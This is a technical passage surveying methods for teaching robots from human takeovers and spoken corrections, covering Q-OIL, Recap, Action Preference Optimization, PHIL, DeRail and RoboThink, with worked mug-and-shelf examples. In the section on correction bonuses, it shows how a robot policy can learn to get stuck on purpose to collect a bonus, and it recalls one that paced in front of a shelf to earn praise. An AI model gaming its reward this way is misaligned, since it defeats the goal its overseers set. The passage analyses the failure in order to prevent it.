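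When a robot carrying a mug makes a wrong turn, a person may take over and get the mug to the shelf. If the robot then credits the whole attempt, it will reward the wrong turn too. If the attempt fails despite the takeover, the robot will penalise the person's correction. Fang and colleagues avoid both errors by applying the final outcome only to what the robot did after the last takeover, so earlier actions receive neither credit nor blame for it.

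After repeated rounds of training, the method raised success rates on three two-armed tasks from 36% to 92%, 44% to 88% and 12% to 38%. It also changed how the robot judged progress and speed, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of assigning credit this way. Other systems go further and train the policy with the actions shortly before a takeover labeled as undesirable.

### How a bonus for corrections can reward the mistake

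Teegavarapu and colleagues treat a correction as a hint about where to explore. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to every step the person controls, which makes the robot more likely to try similar actions. The robot still learns from its own reward for completing the task, so it can abandon a clumsy correction once it finds something better.

In ordinary value learning, this bonus would spread to the actions that made the person step in. Consider a version of the mug task with three steps:

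1. The robot heads straight for the glasses and gets stuck.
2. The person takes over and moves the mug round them.
3. The robot puts the mug on the shelf and receives a reward of 1.

The robot could also have gone round the glasses at once, saving a step. Let the discount factor be 0.9 and the bonus 0.5, and assume that a robot stuck at the glasses will now make the corrected move. A critic, here meaning a network that estimates the value of actions, would arrive at these values:

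| Action | No bonus | One critic with the bonus | Two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the glasses | 0.81 | 1.26 | 0.81 |
| Go round at once | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Move round after getting stuck | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

With one critic, the corrected move is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Heading for the glasses leads to that move, so it is worth 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, more than going round at once. The robot therefore learns to get stuck so that it can collect the bonus, for much the same reason that the earlier robot stepped back and forth in front of the shelf to collect praise. Even a small bonus can cause this, because a takeover usually lasts many steps and each step earns the bonus.

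Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward. The optimistic critic adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything that follows from the task critic. Their targets are

$$y_{\text{task}} = r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b\,I + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $b$ is the bonus, $I$ is 1 if the person was in control and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The policy follows the optimistic critic, with a small extra incentive to imitate the corrections. In the example, moving round after getting stuck is still worth 1.4, but heading for the glasses is worth only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot therefore goes round at once, and it also knows what to do if it gets stuck.

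The bonus fades as the robot learns, because the robot's own moves don't earn it. If the stored experience contains 10 corrective moves by the person and 90 similar ones by the robot, the average bonus for that move is 0.05.

Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a 20-by-20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the robot had visited and the robot got stuck, while with two it reached the goal efficiently. In simulated arm tasks, two critics gave stable results with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but one critic failed at the high values. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for a robot hand. Its system predicts the probability of a takeover and uses that prediction to adjust the policy but not the value estimates.

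### Did Q-OIL learn better from real people?

Four people supervised Q-OIL and five alternatives, including Q-OIL without imitation, in 48 runs across two simulated tasks. Q-OIL beat the existing methods with fewer interventions. Agents trained by imitation alone learned something, but they relied too heavily on poor corrections.

One person supervised the training of a real robot arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10% to 50% higher than those of the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort.

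They also used Q-OIL to train a small network that adjusted a frozen VLA on two tasks for a pair of arms. The strongest alternative was the same method without the bonus:

| Task | Success without the bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Training steps under human control, without the bonus and with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 25%, 18% |
| Pour coffee beans into a beaker | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 24%, 11% |

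The difference on the backpack task is too large to be explained by luck in the test attempts, but luck could explain the coffee result. Training on a real robot also varies from run to run, and a single supervisor's habits may suit one method better than another. The simulated runs with four people make it more likely that the advantage is real, at least for short tabletop tasks with a clear measure of success.

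Q-OIL depends on that measure of success because it doesn't learn that the person objected to anything. In the example, heading for the glasses scores less than going round only because it takes a step longer. If the person took over because the mug was passing above a laptop, and the task reward ignores laptops, the robot would keep little of the lesson after the bonus faded except the incentive to imitate. It might go back to the shorter route, and the person would have to intervene again. Q-OIL suits takeovers that help a robot reach a goal it already has, while a penalty or a comparison can also convey what the person wants.

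### The reason for the takeover

People also take over for different reasons. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording the purpose of each takeover, because pulling a robot back from danger teaches it something different from showing it how to recover. If a person jerks the mug away from a child's hand, the robot should learn to avoid that situation, but not to copy the movement. If the person steers round the glasses, the movement itself is worth repeating.

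Q-OIL would give both motions the same bonus, and RLIF would penalise both approaches in the same way. A person may even take the mug because they want to drink from it. A robot that penalised its last few seconds would then learn to avoid a good way of carrying the mug.

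## When the speaker or the robot has to be corrected mid-task

People also use words to redirect a robot while it is working. A remark like "the red one, no, the blue one" can have three causes.

In a self-repair, speakers revise their own words, as when someone who wanted the blue mug all along says "red" by mistake and then corrects it. In a third-position repair, the speaker corrects the listener's interpretation. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes the sequence: one person speaks, the other's response shows how they understood it, and the first person can then correct any misunderstanding. If someone asks for the mug on the right and the robot reaches for the one on its own right, the person might say, "No, my right." In a change of goal, nobody has made a mistake, as when the person wanted the red mug but then noticed that it was dirty.

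The robot may end up fetching the blue mug in all three cases, but it should learn something different from each. It should change how it interprets similar phrases only after a misreading, because in a self-repair or a change of goal it understood the words correctly. If the person only misspoke, the robot also shouldn't conclude that they ever wanted the red mug.

### Replacing part of an instruction

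A repair usually replaces one part of an instruction and leaves the rest in force. "No, the blue one" doesn't mention the shelf, so the robot should still use the same shelf. Suppose someone asks for "the mug" on the upper shelf and the robot picks a white one. Its record of the request should change like this:

| | Mug | Shelf | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's first reading | White | Upper | Not specified |
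| After "nice and steady, but not there" | White | Not upper | Steady |
| After "no, wait, the shelf was right, it's the wrong mug" | Not white | Upper | Steady |

The last remark contains two repairs, a self-repair about the shelf and a third-position repair about the mug.

When the speaker says "the shelf was right" after "not there," the robot should delete the objection and keep both the original request and the repair as evidence for the upper shelf. If it kept the objection and only added the repair as evidence, the two could cancel out and leave the robot undecided, as in the earlier shelf example. FLEX similarly deleted a feature from its list after "Wait, ignore the bowl now."

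In *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections*, an early attempt to teach robots this skill, Röder and Eppe (2022) appended each correction to the original instruction and trained a neural network to work out what it replaced. After "grasp the cube" and "actually, the green", the robot has to take "grasp" and "cube" from the first sentence and "green" from the second, since a green block of another shape may also be on the table. A simulated instructor issued the correction when the simulated arm interacted with the wrong object, and the robot learned by trial and error from a reward for reaching the goal.

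With two objects, the robot could succeed by switching to the other one whenever a correction arrived. Pushing the right object out of three was a better test, and learning it took millions of steps. Röder and Eppe left out the tasks that were too hard for their learning method. Their corrections came from templates, so the experiment doesn't show how a robot would cope with the way people phrase them.

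### BlockWorld-Repairs

Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, collected real corrections for the BlockWorld-Repairs dataset. Online workers told a simulated robot which of ten blank blocks to move and where to put it. The robot, which was designed to make mistakes, pointed to its choice and waited for the worker to correct it. The 795 dialogues contain 629 corrections of the block and 635 of the position.

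Many corrections, such as "the block to the right", make sense only in relation to the robot's wrong guess. The robot therefore has to reject the guess but still use it as a reference point.

The researchers then put 22 people in the robot's place and compared them with three models that process images and text. The figures show how often each picked the right block:

| | From the instruction | After the repair |
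|---|---|---|
| People | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, without extra training | 26% | 50% |
| LLaVA 1.5, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| Idefics2, trained on the task | 21% | 43% |

People may have fallen well short of 100% because some corrections were unclear. The original robot always chose correctly after a correction, however badly the worker phrased it, so workers had no reason to try again.

Training on repairs helped, but how much depended on the training method. Without this training, LLaVA picked the right block 13% of the time on the full set of repairs and Idefics2 never did, while random guessing would score 10%. Ordinary training on instructions and repairs raised these scores to 44% and 26%, but it teaches a model to reproduce the whole dialogue, including the robot's wrong guess. When Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues scored only the final answer during training, the models reached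 54% and 47%.

The wrong guess was only part of the problem. Leaving it out of the scoring but keeping the person's words gave 37% and 32%, and LLaVA did worse this way than with ordinary training. The better method also didn't help the models decide where to put the block.

Newer models do much better on related tests. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) gave language models written descriptions of scenes from a real robot. GLM-5 correctly kept its action in 96.1% of cases where only the instruction's wording changed, and correctly changed it in 84.3% of cases where the task changed. Three smaller models were also better at keeping an action than at changing it. But each instruction stood alone, so the models didn't have to work out which part of an earlier request still applied.

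### Why a moving robot may not follow the new instruction

After a robot understands a correction, its policy still has to carry it out from wherever the arm is. In many systems, understanding the correction is no longer the main obstacle.

*DeRail* (2026) tested mid-task corrections by changing the instruction partway through simulated tasks. On LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, the VLA π0.5 completed the new task 90% of the time if the change came at step 10 but only 34% if it came at step 25. On CALVIN, another benchmark, it succeeded 5.8% of the time when the change came between steps 15 and 21. The researchers had discarded any actions left over from the old instruction, so these didn't cause the failures.

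Even after researchers trained a policy on the instruction "remain still", it often kept moving towards an object it was already near. This is probably because, in the ordinary demonstrations used for training, a gripper close to a bowl nearly always goes on to grasp it, so the policy can predict the next move from the camera image alone. A spoken "stop" should therefore trigger a halt that doesn't depend on the policy.

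In *Causeway*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness inside three VLAs. When they swapped the instruction but kept the image fixed, the planned motion changed 10 to 100 times less just before contact with an object than at the start of the approach. Yet when they placed the arm in a position familiar from demonstrations of the new task, success returned to about its normal level, as long as the first task hadn't disturbed the scene. Their method steers the policy's internal signals so that it moves the arm back to such a position. This raised success after a change of instruction from 3–26% to 47–65%, depending on the model.

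The remedy in *DeRail* exaggerates whatever influence the new instruction still has. The robot asks its policy for an action under each instruction and moves by

$$a = a_{\text{new}} + w\,(a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})$$

where $w$ is larger when the arm is closer to the usual path of the old task. If the old instruction gives 10 mm to the right, the new one gives 8 mm to the right and $w$ is 6, the arm moves 4 mm to the left. This raised π0.5's success on CALVIN from 5.8% to 54.6%. It can't help where both instructions produce the same action, because there is no difference to exaggerate.

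### Undoing before redoing

*RoboThink* uses a simpler method. An AI model such as Claude Opus 5.5 watches the robot and rewrites the instruction when the request changes or the robot has misheard it. Before starting the new task, the robot executes its past commands in reverse order and opposite direction, with the gripper open. This returns the arm to a position the policy has learned to start from and requires no training.

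The researchers tested Fast-WAM and Cosmos Policy, two policies that also predict how the scene will change. In the first two rows below, the person corrected the request after the robot had carried out three short runs of actions. Both policies received the correct instruction in those rows, so the gain comes from undoing. The last two rows show a comparison with a robot that never received the correct instruction.

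| Correction | Fast-WAM | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Person changes the task | 7% → 91% | 20% → 100% |
| Person changes the object | 71% → 100% | 47% → 100% |
| Robot misheard the task | 0% → 96% | 0% → 100% |
| Robot misheard the object | 53% → 98% | 44% → 98% |

The 53% in the last row is odd because the robot was told to fetch a different object, yet it still fetched the requested one in about half of the attempts. The policy had probably learned which object people usually want in that scene and made little use of the words. The tests with changed objects may therefore make following a correction look easier than it is.

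A robot with this system also has to distinguish a new request from a rewording of the old one. When it retraced its steps after every rewrite, success on reworded requests fell from 73% to 68%, and from 81% to 59% when a constant fault pushed the arm off course. Retracing can't cancel such a fault, because the fault pushes the arm in the same direction on the way back and doubles the displacement. But when the robot waited to retrace until the AI model flagged the task as wrong, it completed only 56% and 76% of misheard tasks. Under the final rule, the robot retraces its steps at the first rewrite if its instruction differed from the person's request, and otherwise only if it is doing the wrong task.

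### Teaching a policy to use feedback on its motion

Undoing an action reverses its result but doesn't correct how the robot moves. To test feedback on motion, the researchers added a hidden drift to every command, for example one that kept pulling the hand to the left. The AI model compared the commanded motion with the actual one and gave advice such as "push right, slightly".

Adding this advice to the untrained policy's prompt lowered its success rate from 42% to 16% under a random drift and from 96% to 84% with no drift. The policy moved the same way when the advice was reversed, so it was reacting to the presence of extra text rather than its meaning. With no drift, a meaningless 38-word note reduced success from 96% to 51%.

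The researchers trained the policy to use the advice in three steps:

1. The robot practises under various drifts. The AI model estimates the drift, and the researchers subtract that estimate from the planned motion to get the motion the policy should learn.
2. In half of the training samples, they replace the advice with advice about a different drift and change the target motion to match.
3. They give the advice only to the part of the network that produces motion, and keep it away from the part that interprets the scene.

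Suppose the policy plans to move 5 mm left. The target is 3 mm left if the advice describes a 2 mm drift to the left, and 7 mm left if it describes a 2 mm drift to the right. The image is the same in both cases, so the policy can produce the correct move only by using the advice. Adding these altered samples raised success from 47% to 82% under a constant drift and from 56% to 80% under a random one.

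The full method was tested on three benchmarks, and the changes in success were:

| Benchmark | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO (one arm) | 9% → 87% | 42% → 84% | 96% → 89% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | 12% → 74% | 31% → 56% | 91% → 91% |
| RoboCasa (arm on a mobile base) | 0% → 25% | 3% → 30% | 50% → 49% |

This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to follow feedback on its motion. But the feedback came from an AI model with exact measurements and described a mechanical fault. The policy would also need training on preferences, such as a request to move "more gently". The robot also stood still for about eight seconds each time it queried the AI model.

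### What one sentence can repair

Kwon and colleagues, whose one-sentence nudges can repair only errors of magnitude, also examined how common such errors are. One annotator classified 133 failing instruction-model pairs from two VLAs. About half were misunderstandings, such as taking "the middle bowl" to mean the one in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row. In nearly a quarter, the robot picked the wrong object, and in 5% to 7% it abandoned the task after the first step. The remaining 22% to 23% were errors of magnitude, in which the robot had the right target but moved too far, not far enough or with the wrong force.

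Tests on a real arm fitted this classification. After the researchers moved the robot's base, the robot kept missing its grasps. They then gave one correction for each failing set of ten trials. Success rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. The robot failed every time at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, with or without a correction. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves, so other people's corrections may work less well.

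Changing the instruction can fix some of the other failures, but it can also make performance worse. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a language model to find wordings that help a frozen VLA. They also trained a predictor of the improvement, defined as the success rate with the new wording minus the success rate with the original instruction. The system uses the new wording only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold.

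To set the threshold, the researchers collect cases in which rewording lowered success and choose a value higher than the predicted improvement in about 90% of them. In new cases of the same kind, the system should reword at most about 10% of the instructions it would be better to leave alone. In simulation, it reworded 9.3% of such instructions, compared with 38.9% when it reworded whenever the predicted improvement was zero or more. On a real robot, the share fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. Overall success in simulation rose by only one percentage point, from 75.0% to 76.0%, partly because the system also passed up some helpful rewordings.

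The system decides at the start of an attempt whether to reword the instruction, and otherwise uses the original. This default is sensible when only the wording is in doubt. But if the person has just said "it's the wrong mug", the original instruction may have led to the mistake, and the robot should undo its motion or ask a question instead.

### Actions that can't be undone, and when to ask

Retracing a motion returns the arm to its earlier position but doesn't undo every change the arm has made, such as spilling coffee from a mug. RoboThink opens the gripper while retracing, so a robot that was already carrying the wrong mug would drop it. The robot would need to keep its grip until it had put the mug back on the counter.

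A robot therefore needs to know when it can safely stop. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) labels each step of a household task by whether the robot can interrupt it at once, at the next safe point or not at all. In tests on a humanoid robot, the system interrupted the current step at the right moment in every trial. For ordinary new requests, however, it keeps every step of the existing plan and fits the new steps around them. That works for "bring a spoon too", but a robot fetching the wrong mug has to remove a step from its plan.

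The cost of a mistake also determines how sure the robot should be before it acts. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, gives a rule for choosing between acting, asking and refusing. In Derner's example, acting on an ambiguous instruction costs 5, an unnecessary question costs 1, and acting on a clear instruction or questioning an ambiguous one costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability that the instruction is clear and $L$ is the cost of acting when it is ambiguous, acting has an expected cost of $L(1-p)$ and asking has an expected cost of $p$. The robot should act if

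$$p > \frac{L}{L+1}$$

With $L$ = 5, the robot needs to be more than 83% sure. If a mistake would spill coffee over a laptop and $L$ is 50, it needs to be more than 98% sure. If the robot is only starting to reach for a mug and can easily turn back, $L$ might be 1, and being more than 50% sure is enough. The same remark can therefore be worth a question just before the robot pours but not while it is still reaching.

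The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Derner estimates them by sampling a language model's answer ten times and combining the votes with separate scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk. On household instructions, the average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods, and the system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Small models made these decisions from written instructions, so the tests didn't include a robot already moving.

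The robot should also ask questions that the person can answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, choose questions for how well they separate the possible objects and how easy they are to answer. Asking for a mug's height in centimetres might identify it exactly, but most people would find its colour easier to give. The robot should then check that the reply resolves the ambiguity. In one dialogue from *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), the robot mentions that there are two white mugs, and the person agrees that they look similar without saying which one they mean.

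If a person tells a robot "the shelf was right, it's the wrong mug" and there are only two mugs, the robot doesn't need to ask which one they want. If there are three, it should ask which of the other two to bring. It can carry the wrong mug back to the counter while it waits for an answer, because it will have to do that either way.

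## Training a policy so that a rejected action does not return

A robot that follows a correction during one task can still make the same mistake in the next. To prevent this, training has to make the rejected action less likely. Training the robot to copy the person's correction often doesn't do that.

Suppose the person wants the mug on the lower shelf. Halfway across the kitchen, the robot turns towards the upper shelf 75% of the time and towards the lower one 25% of the time. Whenever it reaches the upper shelf, the person takes over and moves the mug down. A robot that imitates these takeovers learns what to do at the upper shelf. But the person never controlled the arm at the turn, so the robot has no new example to copy there:

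| | Before | After imitating the takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot turns towards the upper shelf | 75% | 75% |
| Robot moves the mug down after reaching the upper shelf | 5% | 80% |
| Mug ends up on the lower shelf | 29% | 85% |

Success nearly triples, yet the robot turns the wrong way as often as before.

Imitation can also teach a robot to recover from mistakes it hasn't made. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate two kinds of takeover. In one, the operator watched the robot and stepped in when an error occurred or seemed likely. In the other, the operator saw a preview of the robot's next movements and stepped in before the error. The researchers counted recovery movements in attempts where nothing had gone wrong. Over 120 successful attempts for each kind of takeover, policies trained on takeovers without the preview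 made 214 unnecessary recoveries, while those trained on takeovers with the preview made 21.

### Recap: labelling good and bad actions

Recap, the method Physical Intelligence used to train its VLA $\pi^*_{0.6}$, keeps bad actions in the training data but labels them as bad. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator takes over during some of them.
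2. A neural network learns a value function, which predicts from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Failure counts as a very large number of steps.
3. The system uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage. If the advantage is above a threshold for that task, the action gets the label "Advantage: positive". Otherwise, it gets "Advantage: negative".
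4. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the input always contains the positive label.

The policy can still produce the rejected action, but mainly in response to the negative label. How often the action returns under the positive label depends on how accurate the labels were. In simplified form, the probability of action $a$ is

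$$P(a \mid \text{positive}) \propto P(a)\,P(\text{positive} \mid a)^{w}$$

where $P(a)$ is how common the action is in the data and $w$ is normally 1.

In the mug example, suppose the system wrongly labels a fifth of the turns towards the upper shelf as positive, and correctly labels four-fifths of the turns towards the lower shelf as positive. The upper shelf scores 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 and the lower shelf 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so the robot would still turn the wrong way 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) = 43% of the time. With $w$ = 2, this falls to 16%, but high values of $w$ can make the robot move too aggressively. Amin and colleagues found it easier to adjust the threshold.

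Human corrections get the positive label whatever their estimated advantage. This assumes that people correct well, but the takeovers Teegavarapu and colleagues studied were often clumsy. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it might not find, and let it learn details such as speed from its own attempts.

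Recap also keeps the robot's actions before a takeover in the data and labels them using the value function. If the person rescues the attempt, it counts as a success, so the only penalty for a wrong turn is the extra time. Suppose the trip takes 20 more steps after a correct turn, and 35 after a wrong turn and a rescue. If the robot turns the wrong way three times in four, the average is 31.25 steps, which gives the wrong turn an advantage of −3.75 and the correct turn +11.25. Recap can therefore learn to avoid the wrong turn, but only because the detour was slower.

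### What Recap changed

The results below compare the final model with the same model before it practised on the robot:

| Task | Successful completions per hour | Success rate after Recap |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Up 50% | Above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | More than doubled | Below 90%, with about half as many failures as before |
| Make a double espresso | More than doubled | Above 90%, with about half as many failures as before |
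| Assemble packaging boxes | Doubled, after an initial drop | About 90% for folding and labelling the box |

The T-shirt result came from two rounds of 300 attempts without takeovers, so the robot can improve from its own successes and failures. For the boxes, each round had 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. On the T-shirt task, Recap achieved far higher throughput than two other ways of learning from the same data. One of these, advantage-weighted regression, gives bad actions little weight, whereas Recap learns from them under a separate label.

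These figures don't show whether any particular mistake disappeared, but another experiment does. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up. The researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the original policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. A collar facing down counted as a failure, so that mistake occurred in at most 3% of the tests.

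This is strong evidence that Recap can remove a specific fault. But the robot always started with the same shirt in the same position, so the fault might return with other clothes. Removing the fault also took 1,200 attempts, far more than most people would want to supervise at home to correct one fault.

Recap can in principle preserve a good motion from a failed attempt. Once the robot has turned towards the wrong shelf, the value function should already predict failure. The steady carry that follows doesn't make the outcome worse, so its advantage is close to zero. However, each step lowers the reward by one point, so when a slow carry and a fast one both succeed, the fast one has the higher advantage, and the robot could lose the steadiness that the person praised. To prevent this, the people marking the attempts would have to count a hurried carry as a failure.

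### Penalising the last steps before a takeover

In *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed Action Preference Optimization for VLAs that output movements as tokens, discrete units like those language models use for text. The method treats the robot's last 10 steps before each takeover as undesirable, and the person's corrections, the original demonstrations and the robot's other actions as desirable. It doesn't need a value function.

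For each action, the method compares its probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}$$

where $o$ is what the robot observes. Training tries to maximise $\lambda\,\sigma(r - z)$ for desirable actions and $\lambda\,\sigma(z - r)$ for undesirable ones. Here σ is the logistic function, $z$ measures how far the whole policy has moved from the old one, and λ is the weight of the example.

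Suppose the wrong turn is undesirable, with $z$ = 0 and λ = 1. Reducing its probability from 75% to 25% raises the score from 0.50 to 0.75, but reducing it further to 7.5% raises the score only to 0.91. These diminishing gains limit the pressure to keep changing the policy.

The method sets the weight λ by comparing movements rather than tokens, because two different tokens can stand for almost the same movement. One token might mean "move 10 mm left" and another "move 11 mm left". If training makes only the first less likely, the robot may use the second and repeat almost the same mistake. The method therefore gives an undesirable action more weight when the policy's current movement is close to it, and a desirable action more weight when the policy's current movement is far from it.

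In four simulated tasks, Xia and colleagues collected 50 attempts per task with takeovers. The average success rates after training were:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and corrections | 39.0% |
| Imitation with more weight on corrections | 39.5% |
| Good and bad labels, without the extra weighting | 43.5% |
| Action Preference Optimization | 48.0% |

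Imitation alone brought no improvement, which supports using the robot's mistakes. The evidence for the extra weighting is weaker, because most of its benefit came from one task, making coffee. It made no difference on two of the other tasks.

Action Preference Optimization raised a real robot arm's success at fitting a square piece onto a stick from 13 to 17 out of 20 attempts. When the researchers moved the stick, the method succeeded 11 times, the original policy 5 times and imitation twice. The method also led to less forgetting. After training on altered versions of three simulated tasks, success on the original versions fell from 39.3% to 30.7% with imitation but rose to 45.3% with Action Preference Optimization.

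In a longer experiment, the researchers updated the policy after every 20 attempts, and people gradually had to take over less often. This is indirect evidence that mistakes became rarer. But the researchers didn't track whether the specific actions marked as undesirable came back, and fewer takeovers could also mean the robot had improved elsewhere.

The ten-step rule can easily mark the wrong action as a failure. The real-robot demonstrations ran at 20 actions per second, so ten steps last half a second. People can take that long just to react, and they often wait much longer before taking over. If the robot turned towards the wrong shelf three seconds before the takeover, the marked steps would contain only the steady carrying that the person liked. Training would then discourage the carrying and leave the wrong turn uncorrected. The demonstrations offer some protection because they make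 up half of each training batch, while the marked failures make up only a quarter. But they can protect steady carrying only if they include it in similar situations.

### Recording what the robot would have done

In PHIL, a method from Jiang and colleagues, the operator wears an extended reality headset that shows the path the gripper will follow over the next 1.5 seconds. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it, so there is no need to guess which past actions were wrong.

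During the takeover, the policy still makes a prediction every half second, but the robot doesn't carry it out. The system stores every prediction except the last as rejected and pairs it with what the robot actually did over the next 1.5 seconds. The operator lets go when the preview looks right again, so the system treats the last prediction as accepted and doesn't use it as a negative example. A three-second takeover might produce six predictions, five of them rejected.

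The two movements in each pair start from the same state, which is hard to arrange once a robot has acted on a bad prediction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\ell^- - \ell^+\big)$$

leaving out a scaling factor. Here $\ell^-$ is the policy's error in reproducing the rejected movement and $\ell^+$ is its error in reproducing the correction. The loss falls as the policy becomes better at the correction relative to the rejected movement. The policy also continues to imitate the original demonstrations.

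Across all tasks and numbers of demonstrations, PHIL raised average success from 44.0% to 70.3% for a diffusion policy and from 57.8% to 76.9% for a VLA, compared with imitation. But PHIL used early takeovers and the imitation policies used ordinary ones. To separate the two effects, Jiang and colleagues tested different combinations with few demonstrations and five correction episodes per condition. Each percentage comes from 25 attempts:

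| Training and takeovers | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Put lemon in drawer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| Imitation, ordinary takeovers | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| Imitation, early takeovers | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| Imitation, a mixture | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL, ordinary takeovers | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
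| PHIL, early takeovers | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| PHIL, a mixture | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

Using the rejected predictions raised the average from 40% to 54% with the same early takeovers, but lowered it from 37% to 31% with ordinary takeovers. One likely reason is that the operator in the ordinary condition wore no headset and couldn't see the predictions, so keeping control didn't mean rejecting them. Some of those predictions may have been fine.

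The same error can occur with a headset. If an operator takes a full second to notice a good preview and let go, the system will store at least one acceptable prediction as rejected.

Surprisingly, mixed takeovers gave imitation its best average but made PHIL perform worse than the starting policy on three of the four tasks. With them, imitation did about as well as PHIL did at its best. The advantage of negative examples therefore depends heavily on how people provide them.

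The earlier takeovers caused the drop in unnecessary recoveries from 214 to 21. Both sets of policies had learned by imitation, so the drop doesn't show the effect of negative examples either. The study didn't count how often the robot later repeated a movement the operator had rejected.

### Where the lost probability goes

When training makes one action less likely, other actions become more likely. Suppose the robot puts the mug on the upper shelf 60% of the time, on the edge of the counter 30% of the time and on the lower shelf, where it belongs, 10% of the time. Training then cuts the upper shelf to 4% without showing the robot where the mug belongs. If the other two options keep their relative odds, the robot now chooses the lower shelf 24% of the time and the edge of the counter 72% of the time, so the mug is more likely to break than before.

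A correction paired with the rejected action gives the robot a better alternative, but PHIL's preference loss depends only on the difference between the policy's errors on the two actions. Suppose the error for the correction rises from 1.0 to 1.5 while the error for the rejected action rises from 1.2 to 3.0. The difference grows from 0.2 to 1.5, so the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.20 even though the policy has become worse at the correction. The policy may then take an action that appears in neither example. This could help explain why PHIL did so badly with mixed takeovers, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test that.

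Recap has less of this problem because it never directly lowers an action's probability, but it can only select from behaviour in its data. If the robot has never turned towards the lower shelf and nobody has shown it how, the positive label can't reliably produce that turn. Amin and colleagues rely on chance variation in the robot's actions and on human takeovers to introduce new behaviour.

Negative labels can also make a robot less likely to repeat the good parts of a failed attempt. Suppose the robot carries mugs steadily 80% of the time and turns to the upper shelf 75% of the time. It carries a mug steadily to the upper shelf, and the person says "nice and steady, but not there". If the robot treats the whole attempt as bad and halves the odds of everything it did, the wrong turn falls to 60% and steady carrying falls to 67%. If it applies the criticism only to the turn, steady carrying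 stays at 80%.

Xia and colleagues' experiments suggest that comparing long stretches of behaviour can make a policy worse. They tested TPO, a method that compares trajectories instead of judging individual actions, on the vision-language-action model π0-FAST. TPO lowered the success rate from 68% to 48% on one task and from 64% to 52% on another, while their own method raised it to 76% and 74%. They attribute TPO's instability to the fact that it picks negative examples at random, so comparing trajectories may not itself be the cause.

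### Attaching a reason to each correction

OopsieRecover, which turns a takeover and a spoken explanation into a rule, can criticise one property of a movement without marking everything else as bad. Each rule has the form

$$C = C_{\text{gate}}\,\big(C_{\text{correction}} + \lambda\,C_{\text{task}}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, and the task term keeps the robot moving towards its goal.

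For "keep the mug upright near the shelf", the gate could be 1 within 20 cm of the shelf, and the correction term could be the tilt in degrees. A vision-language model proposes the rule, and the system checks that the average tilt was higher before the person took over than while they were in control. If the check fails, the model revises the rule.

The system sets the threshold for too much tilt at the lowest score recorded while the gate was open just before the takeover. If the tilt went from 8° to 15° to 30° in that period, the threshold would be 8°. This works if the behaviour was bad throughout the period. If the period began when the mug was tilted by only 1°, the rule would later trigger almost every time the robot approached the shelf. Like the ten-step rule, this one can treat some acceptable behaviour as bad, but the result is unnecessary steering rather than a lost skill.

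When a rule triggers, the VLA proposes several short movements, and the system predicts their effects and chooses the movement with the lowest cost. The VLA doesn't change, so it still tends to tilt the mug. If 90% of its proposals tilt the mug, all the proposals in a set of ten will do so 35% of the time. Bahety and colleagues sometimes add simple movements in fixed directions to give the system more options.

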